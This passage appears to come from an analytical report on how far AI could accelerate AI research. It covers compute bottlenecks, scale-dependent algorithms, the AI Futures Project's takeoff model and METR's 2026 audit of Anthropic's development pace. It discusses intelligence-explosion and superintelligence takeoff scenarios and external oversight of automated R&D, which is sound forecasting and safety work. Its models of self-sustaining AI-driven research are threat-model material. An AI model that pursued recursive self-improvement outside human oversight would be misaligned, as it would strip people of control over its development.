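At ρ = −0.5, the maximum speedup is 2², or 4x, however many AI researchers the company has and however clever they are. By the same formula, a software speedup of 1.5x is possible only if ρ is above about −1.7, 3x only if it is above −0.63, and 10x only if it is above −0.30.

Economists usually express the same property as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes and there is no ceiling on the speedup. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the ceiling gets lower as σ falls. Cobb-Douglas has σ equal to 1. Speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x require elasticities above 0.37, 0.61 and 0.77 respectively.

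| Exponent ρ | Elasticity σ | Maximum software speedup | Labour uplift for 1.5x | Labour uplift for 3x | Labour uplift for 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 3x | impossible | impossible |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4x | 2.5x | 42x | impossible |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 10.1x | 2.4x | 16x | about 560 million x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 2.3x | 12x | about 810x |
| 0 | 1 | none | 2.25x | 9x | 100x |

Extra labour yields less and less speedup well before the ceiling, so the practical limit is considerably lower. At ρ = −0.3, a 10x speedup is possible in theory but would take hundreds of millions of times as much labour. A 1.5x speedup takes 2 to 3 times as much labour in every row of the table.

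The equal weights are an assumption, and they matter as much as the exponent. At ρ = −0.5, the ceiling would be 16x instead of 4x if compute had a weight of one-quarter, and 1.8x if it had a weight of three-quarters. AI 2027's small Slack poll, in which the median researcher expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute, suggests a weight below one-half.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

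The only direct estimate for AI research comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the companies' response should show how easily they could substitute it for staff.

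In the baseline calculation, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute. An elasticity of 2.6 would make labour and compute strong substitutes, so limited compute would not put a ceiling on any of the three speedups.

However, researchers may need to test their ideas in training runs nearly as large as those for the company's best models. Progress then depends on how many of these near-frontier experiments the company can afford. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with this measure and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments has no effect, so even a 1.5x speedup is impossible.

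The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, even relative to wages, because frontier training runs grew so quickly. Over the same years, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Spending a growing share on an input that is getting cheaper suggests that it is replacing labor, whereas spending a growing share on one that is getting more expensive suggests that the company cannot do without it.

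The data are too limited to show which calculation is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes from year to year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

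The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. An error of the same size every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would affect it.

Neither calculation gives a precise ceiling. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the baseline elasticity fell from 2.6 to 0.89. At 0.89, labour and compute are weak complements and the ceiling is above 300x. In the near-frontier calculation, adding two standard errors to the estimate, using the larger of the two error measures they report, gives an elasticity of about 0.74 and a ceiling of about 7x, which would allow a 3x speedup but not a 10x one.

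Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and ask companies to publish their spending on experiments over time. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. On the limited data available, they think a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They are unsure whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves limits on experiment compute to future research.

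### Short-run and long-run limits

Forecasters lack good data on AI research, so they have borrowed estimates from other industries. Davidson reports that these estimates put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from just under 2x to about 100x. In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett used an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing. With equal weights, this gives a ceiling of about 5x, which would allow a 3x software speedup but not a 10x one.

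Forethought's note gives several reasons why such figures may overstate the limit. One is that most of the figures describe what happens within a year or so of a change in the workforce. Over longer periods, labour and capital seem to substitute for each other about as well as in a Cobb-Douglas production function. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because producers adapt. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, it has too few machines for them, but over time its owners find production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson argues that an AI company with millions of fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise its work in days or weeks instead of decades, so the short-run ceiling would apply only briefly.

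This argument depends on whether there are better ways to do research with little compute and abundant labour. Davidson suggests methods such as running smaller experiments and stopping runs early, which are largely the ones behind AI 2027's 5x estimate. None of these has a close equivalent in a washing machine factory, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. But thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner, and a company would have to run experiments to test its new methods.

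The borrowed estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while full automation of AI research would change it by several factors of ten. The estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones, which might make better use of each experiment.

Another objection, which Eth and Davidson also make, is that as software becomes more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down.

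Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would make a 10x speedup possible. Much of the support for this range is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10x is implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. Because the range partly assumes that a 10x speedup is possible, it isn't independent evidence for that possibility.

Davidson and more sceptical forecasters disagree less than they appear to. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives similar progress about a 15% chance. A 100,000-fold gain in a year would require an average software speedup of about 5x if software efficiency now improves tenfold a year, or about 10x if it improves threefold.

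### Algorithms that need large training runs

Fixed compute could slow software progress in another way, even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so their benefits stop growing when training compute stops growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of past progress came from such algorithms. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute each. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. Epoch AI cites this comparison as evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

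They then extrapolated these trends to the training compute typical of notable AI models in 2023, well below that of the largest runs, and estimated that software had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7x |
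| All other improvements in the study | 2.6x |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. In training runs about a million times smaller, all the improvements together might save only a factor of 20.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved with fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant, fairly small scale. If the same ratio applied today and training compute stopped growing, a 3x software speedup would produce only about 1.6x the recent pace, and a 10x speedup about 5.4x. Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the Transformer, so the pace would have been far slower without another breakthrough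 of that size.

Scale dependence also makes near-frontier experiments more valuable, because small runs can understate or overstate how useful an algorithm will be in a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Scale dependence weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade, since measured efficiency could have kept rising while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because larger training runs were making the Transformer more valuable.

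The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute and did not test improvements in data or post-training. Capabilities also improved in the year before Epoch AI's newsletter without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI attributes this mainly to better data. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues treat one recent design, the mixture of experts, as a constant 2x gain, while *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, growing with scale.

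Davidson's November 2026 argument that this effect is small depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If a company adopted the Transformer and then only trained larger models, its software would seem to improve every year compared with the LSTM, but would not improve at all compared with its own software from the year before. If companies measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses, their figures leave out most of the growing advantage of old discoveries.

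Some distortion remains, which Davidson illustrates with a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2025, then trains its successor in 2026 with three times as much compute. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match the successor, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the old algorithms would have needed only 2.5 times as much compute to match the new ones. The efficiency gain at fixed compute is therefore 2.5x, which is about a quarter fewer doublings than 3.3x.

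A correction of that size would make little difference to whether research could reach 3x. It could matter more for whether progress sustains itself, because estimates of r are close to the threshold. Reducing an r of 1.2 by a quarter gives 0.9, which is below the threshold. But Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes a deduction for not having the larger computers on which new methods might work, so subtracting the full quarter might count part of the effect twice.

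Fixed computing power might also limit the speedup less if automation arrives later. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that each increase in scale may make a new set of algorithms useful. If so, a company that automated its research after several more years of growth in computing power could have more algorithms left to discover than past progress implies.

### What a measured speedup would reveal

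The ceiling on software speedup must be at least as high as any speedup measured. With equal weights, a 3x speedup would require an elasticity above 0.61, which would rule out the near-zero estimate from the near-frontier calculation but not the manufacturing figure of 0.7. A 10x speedup would require an elasticity above 0.77, which would rule out both. A 1.5x speedup would rule out almost none of the published estimates.

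The requirements are stricter for an overall speedup. A 3x overall speedup requires a 5x software speedup and an elasticity above 0.70, and a 10x overall speedup requires a 19x software speedup and an elasticity above 0.81. The ceiling can't be inferred from a labour uplift alone. Even with the resulting software speedup, it would be hard at first to tell different elasticities apart, since a 10x labour uplift produces a software speedup of 2.3x at ρ = −0.5 and 3.2x under Cobb-Douglas.

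These inferences hold only if experiment compute has followed its previous trend, because doubling compute in the CES function also doubles the ceiling on the speedup. If a company had twice the experiment compute it would otherwise have had, a 3x faster pace would imply only that labour could contribute a factor of 1.5x, which almost any exponent allows. With three times the compute, the ceiling would be at least 3x even if extra labour had no effect.

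A company can't tell from a single measurement of its speedup how much faster its research could still go. At 3x, it might be close to a ceiling of 4x or have no ceiling. It could find out by measuring how much the speedup rises as it adds more AI labour. If it doubled its research labour without adding compute, the speedup would rise from 3x to about 4.2x under Cobb-Douglas, but only to about 3.25x at ρ = −0.5.

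## The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model*. The model combines task automation, returns to research and limits on computing power, each of which accounts for part of takeoff. It simulates the leading AI company's progress from coding assistants to superintelligence and calculates a software speedup at every point. It also uses coding uplift, the speedup AI gives to software engineers, which is usually much larger than the software speedup.

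### Three stages

The first stage ends with the automated coder. In the simulation, AI reaches this milestone when it could do all of a company's coding, using 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as the company's human coders could without AI. This is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be far faster and more numerous than the human coders.

The December version used AI's time horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland each guessed how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace a coding team. The simulation calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires and how soon the company would reach that amount, given its computing power, its staff and AI's help with research.

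In the second stage, AI gains research taste until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. The newer model's definition of this milestone is also less demanding. AI only has to match a company whose researchers are all as good as its best one, whereas AI 2027 also required it to be 30 times faster and more numerous. AI 2027's 25x speedup for this milestone therefore does not apply to the newer model.

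In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Some simulations go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

### How labour, computing power and taste combine

In the model, the share of coding tasks done by AI rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (ρ = −2). If AI did half of them at almost no cost, the company would have as much coding labour as if it employed 2.8 times as many engineers.

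Engineers on larger teams get in each other's way, so the simulation takes roughly the square root of the factor by which the team grows. Having 2.8 times as many engineers is worth about as much as having the original engineers work 1.7 times as fast.

Coding speed then combines with experiment compute to determine experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done. The two inputs are slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.155, so there is a ceiling on what faster coding can achieve alone. The 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2x to about 200x. With a ceiling of 20x, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, the function is roughly

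experiment throughput = (0.63 × compute^−0.155 + 0.37 × coding speed^−0.155)^(−1/0.155)

Both inputs, coding and compute, equal 1 today, and compute is discounted for diminishing returns. If AI did half of all coding, coding would go 1.7 times as fast. With compute unchanged, throughput would rise to only about 1.2 times today's level, so software progress would speed up by about a fifth.

Research taste multiplies whatever the company gets from its experiments:

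research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

pace of software progress = research effort / software efficiency^β

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The simulation assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher has enough research taste to get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces anyone whose taste is worse than its own. AI with the taste of a median researcher raises the company's average by only about 12%, because the better half of the staff still do better without it. AI that matches the best researcher raises the average by a factor of about 3.4.

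The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of these values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It polled AI researchers about how much their work depends on computing power, and a survey with 12 responses informed its assumptions about taste. Treating taste as a general ability is also debatable. Researchers acquire it partly by seeing how experiments turn out, and it may become outdated as the field moves on. If so, AI would need to keep running experiments to keep its taste current, and limited computing power would constrain taste as well as throughput.

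### When better taste sustains itself

Suppose that coding and computing power stop improving once AI does all the research, so that only better taste can speed it up. Let taste double m times for each doubling of effective compute. When software efficiency doubles, research effort grows by a factor of 2^m, but further progress becomes 2^β times as hard:

new pace = old pace × 2^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, meaning taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β works like r in Forethought's model but includes only improvements in taste.

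Lifland's medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so taste would improve too slowly to make each doubling of the speedup faster than the last. Each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before, compared with about 0.7 times in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take 7.4 years under Lifland's medians and 2.8 years at AI 2027's rate.

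The inputs are uncertain enough that 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters still pass the threshold, and 17% accelerate at least as sharply as AI 2027. Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from slower improvement in research taste. The AI Futures Project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect because the quality of a research idea takes longer to check than most things AI has been tested on.

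Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because computing power can keep growing in the simulation. Although only 17% of simulations have a feedback loop as strong as AI 2027's, 38% go from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as quickly as AI 2027's median.

### The December 2025 forecasts

With Lifland's parameters, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and gave an 80% interval of mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

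The median simulation with Lifland's parameters took about five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. The gap was under a year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%. Lifland raised these chances to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with chip design and production and AI's effect on the wider economy. After such adjustments, Lifland's median for the gap was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

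Kokotajlo called the AI Futures Model the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when the automated coder would arrive. He thought that, at this stage, disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one parameter.

### Why the early speedups shrank

The model behind AI 2027's dates put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, using median parameters and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this five-year difference to AI speeding up research less in the new model before it can do all the coding. It attributes about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised parameters (mostly for the time horizon).

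The estimated help from AI shrank partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. In that model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, however much harder the remaining ideas became. Kokotajlo and Lifland had not noticed that they were assuming this.

The old model also raised the speedup too early. It assigned an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, half of the coder's speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the speedup rose from 1x to 5x, it would already be 2.2x at the halfway point. About half of the resulting overestimate came from a programming bug, and the rest from an overly optimistic interpolation method.

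In the AI Futures Model, the speedup stays low until AI can do nearly all coding, because the coding tasks it can't do slow the rest and experiments still need computing power. Under Lifland's median estimates, AI's help with coding at the end of 2025 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many engineers, but the resulting software speedup was only 1.1x.

### Thirty-three parameters

Thomas Kwa designed METR's eight-parameter model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa admired the attempt to model takeoff in detail but warned that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and easier to overfit.

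Kwa was particularly worried about the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. Changing it can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, because small differences compound. If each doubling takes 10% less progress than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the progress that the first doubling took, whereas under exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same amount, it never does. Kokotajlo preferred the accelerating version, reasoning that AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Switching to exponential growth pushed Kokotajlo's own date back five years, to 2034.

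The time horizon an automated coder would need was also unclear. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be necessary. Kwa proposed using direct estimates of uplift instead, and expected them to narrow the range of dates considerably.

Lifland doubted they would narrow it much, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or how fast it was growing. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Model also notes that a handful of parameters account for most of the variation in its results, and that it uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute the automated coder requires.

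The number of parameters is therefore a weaker objection than the choice of measure. A model should give a wide range of dates if the evidence allows one, but the dates here vary by two decades depending on how one extrapolates a test of coding ability, which is a good reason to look for another test.

### The August 2026 revision

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved to mid-2028 by spring 2026, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. They added two alternatives, coding uplift and AI company revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

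They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. Going from 1.5x to 2x doubles the help from 0.5 to 1, and the next doubling leads to 3x. A simple version of the method needs only three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians were:

- a current coding uplift of 2x
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one
- an uplift of 20x at the automated coder.

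Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in May 2028.

The estimate of current uplift is a compromise between conflicting evidence. A METR study of software engineers found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey averaged 4x. The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for the unusually strong model behind the 4x figure gives 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five months in deference to more cautious colleagues.

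Current uplift and the doubling time matter more than the level chosen for the automated coder. If current uplift were 1.2x instead of 2x, the automated coder would arrive a year later. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring its arrival forward by about six months. Raising the automated coder's level from 20x to 32x, the median in the full simulation, would delay its arrival by less than four months.

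Coding uplift could be as high as 32x at a milestone where AI alone is only as productive as the human team, because uplift describes people and AI working together. AI could be slow at the hardest tasks and extremely fast at everything else, in which case people who took over the hardest tasks would speed up the whole project.

Uplift is an imperfect measure of how close AI is to working without programmers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected that no amount of uplift proves AI can do so. A co-author of the post replied that uplift is a reasonable proxy because AI is gradually taking on more of the work until it can do all of it. That is plausible, but under Amdahl's law a 20x uplift is possible with people still doing 5% of the original work, and a company could not dismiss its engineers if AI were unable to do that 5%.

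The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as AI improves, and relies on a guess of how high that revenue would be when AI reaches the automated coder milestone. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, a company can also earn more by raising its margins or using more of its chips to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing parameters for the full model.

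The final forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, still differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The revision also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the simulation now requires the company to train a model before it benefits from better software. Two other changes made them more likely. Early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, led Lifland to assume that taste improves about 10% faster and that the best researchers' advantage is 4x rather than 3.7x. With only these two changes to the December values, each doubling of the speedup from taste alone would take about 7% longer than the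 last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's rate of improvement was higher still, and with Lifland's December value for β it would exceed the threshold.

Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the revised model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later.

### From coding uplift to software speedup

The table combines Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation with the throughput function, leaving out any gain from taste. It has two columns for software speedup because the AI Futures Project has used "coding uplift" in two senses. In December it expressed uplift as an equivalent number of engineers, which requires taking the square root before the rest of the calculation. Later, in August, it described uplift as a speedup for engineers.

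| Coding uplift | Date at a five-month doubling time | Software speedup if uplift means faster engineers | Software speedup if uplift means more engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | March 2026 | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 3x | January 2027 | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 10x | December 2027 | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 20x (automated coder, simple version) | May 2028 | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| 32x (automated coder, full simulation) | September 2028 | 3.0x | 1.8x |

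The December results fit the "more engineers" column better. With Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, engineers became ten times as fast in May 2030, some months after the median date for the automated coder. In both columns, a large coding uplift speeds up software progress much less than it speeds up coding. More experiment compute would narrow this gap slightly. With ten times as much compute and the same human staff, engineers who worked 20 times as fast would bring a software speedup of about 3x instead of 2.6x.

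### Where 1.5x, 3x and 10x fall

A software speedup of 1.5x comes before the automated coder. It requires either engineers who work three times as fast or AI help equivalent to having ten times as many engineers. In the simple extrapolation, the speedup comes 16 months before the automated coder in the first case and five months before it in the second.

A 3x software speedup corresponds to the automated coder milestone or a point somewhat after it. At that milestone, automating coding alone gives a speedup of between 1.7x and 3.0x. Under Kokotajlo's December parameters, AI has the research taste of a median researcher at about that stage, which would add another 12% and bring the total to between 1.9x and 3.3x. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, an AI company would need AI with better research taste to reach 3x.

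A 10x software speedup falls close to the superhuman AI researcher milestone. Matching the best researchers' taste multiplies the gain from coding by about 3.4. The total would be between 5.7x and 10x if coding had not improved since the automated coder milestone, but it would have improved, so the total would be higher. A company could therefore get from 3x to 10x fairly quickly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post quoted median dates from the project's forecast site, based on Kokotajlo's parameters and the uplift method, of October 2027 for the automated coder and November 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The reader also quoted a single run in which the two were only seven months apart.

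An overall speedup comes later in the model than a software speedup of the same size. An overall speedup of 1.5x (2x in software) falls near the automated coder milestone, 3x (5x in software) falls between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and 10x (19x in software) comes after both.

A 10x software speedup would not show that progress could sustain itself. Under Lifland's December medians, a company that had a 10x speedup when it finished automating its research would then slow down unless it kept adding computing power or improving its coding. If taste instead improved at Kokotajlo's rate, with the same β, the company would keep accelerating until it approached the limits of what software can do.

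## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

Most of the models so far depend on a guess about how much AI speeds up research today. In the second half of 2026, METR could check such guesses against a company's internal records. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its assessment on November 5.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

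According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the records covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The 2x figure includes gains from every cause, not only from AI's help.

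### The index behind the estimate

The measurement METR published uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together on one scale, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

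METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption has such a large effect because ability has no natural unit, so analysts have to decide how far apart to place easy and hard tasks. If they space the hardest tasks further apart, the newest models appear to be improving faster.

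The ratio also looks higher because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4x. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

It was also unclear whether progress had accelerated or had only jumped once. Anthropic estimated the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above it. Mythos Preview may have scored higher because Anthropic trained it with an unusual amount of computing power, in which case later models might return to the old pace.

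Mowshowitz considers the one-time jump a valid reading of the public models, but not of the unreleased ones. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. METR could date these models by when most employees got access to them. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the researchers as confident of this.

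Benchmarks need clear instructions and gradable answers, so the finding covers only well-specified tasks, not ones like deciding which experiment to run next. Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link between the scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. Press coverage tended to omit this limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

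Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on more and more benchmarks, so fewer tests can distinguish a good model from a better one. METR has the same difficulty with publicly available models. In a later post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

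### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

In Brinsa's account of the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. They might disagree because they work in different parts of the company, and both could be right about their own part. METR's published report gives no separate figures for the stages of model training.

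AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right widely. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

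Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress were among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe. Those estimates bear most directly on the software speedup, so outside readers have to infer it from the overall pace. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the size of the software speedup, because METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

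### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing lower figures. In April 2026, it said that its acceleration from AI was well short of a sustained doubling and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

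METR also read the private version of that report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

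METR's point was fair because no available method can distinguish 1.97x from 2x. The wording still mattered because Anthropic's safety policy applies at 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

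Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If people did the other 74% of the work at their old speed, that share would imply a labour uplift of about 1.4x under Amdahl's law, or 2.5x with Davidson's guess about how well tasks substitute for one another. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup in informal emoji polls on Slack in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. For both the 26% share and the poll average to be right, AI would have to make people much faster at the work they still lead.

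METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It gave some of the reasons in an earlier survey report, which separated how much faster people finish tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes (METR, 2026). Someone with an AI assistant may take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were never worth doing by hand. They do finish those tasks faster, but this adds little to the company's research.

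The 12x figure is not absurd, though. By the square rule, a labour uplift of 12x would give a software speedup of about 3.5x. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall speedup would be 2.2x, which is close to what METR found by a different method.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa's analysis of code output shows that this increase could correspond to only a small research speedup.

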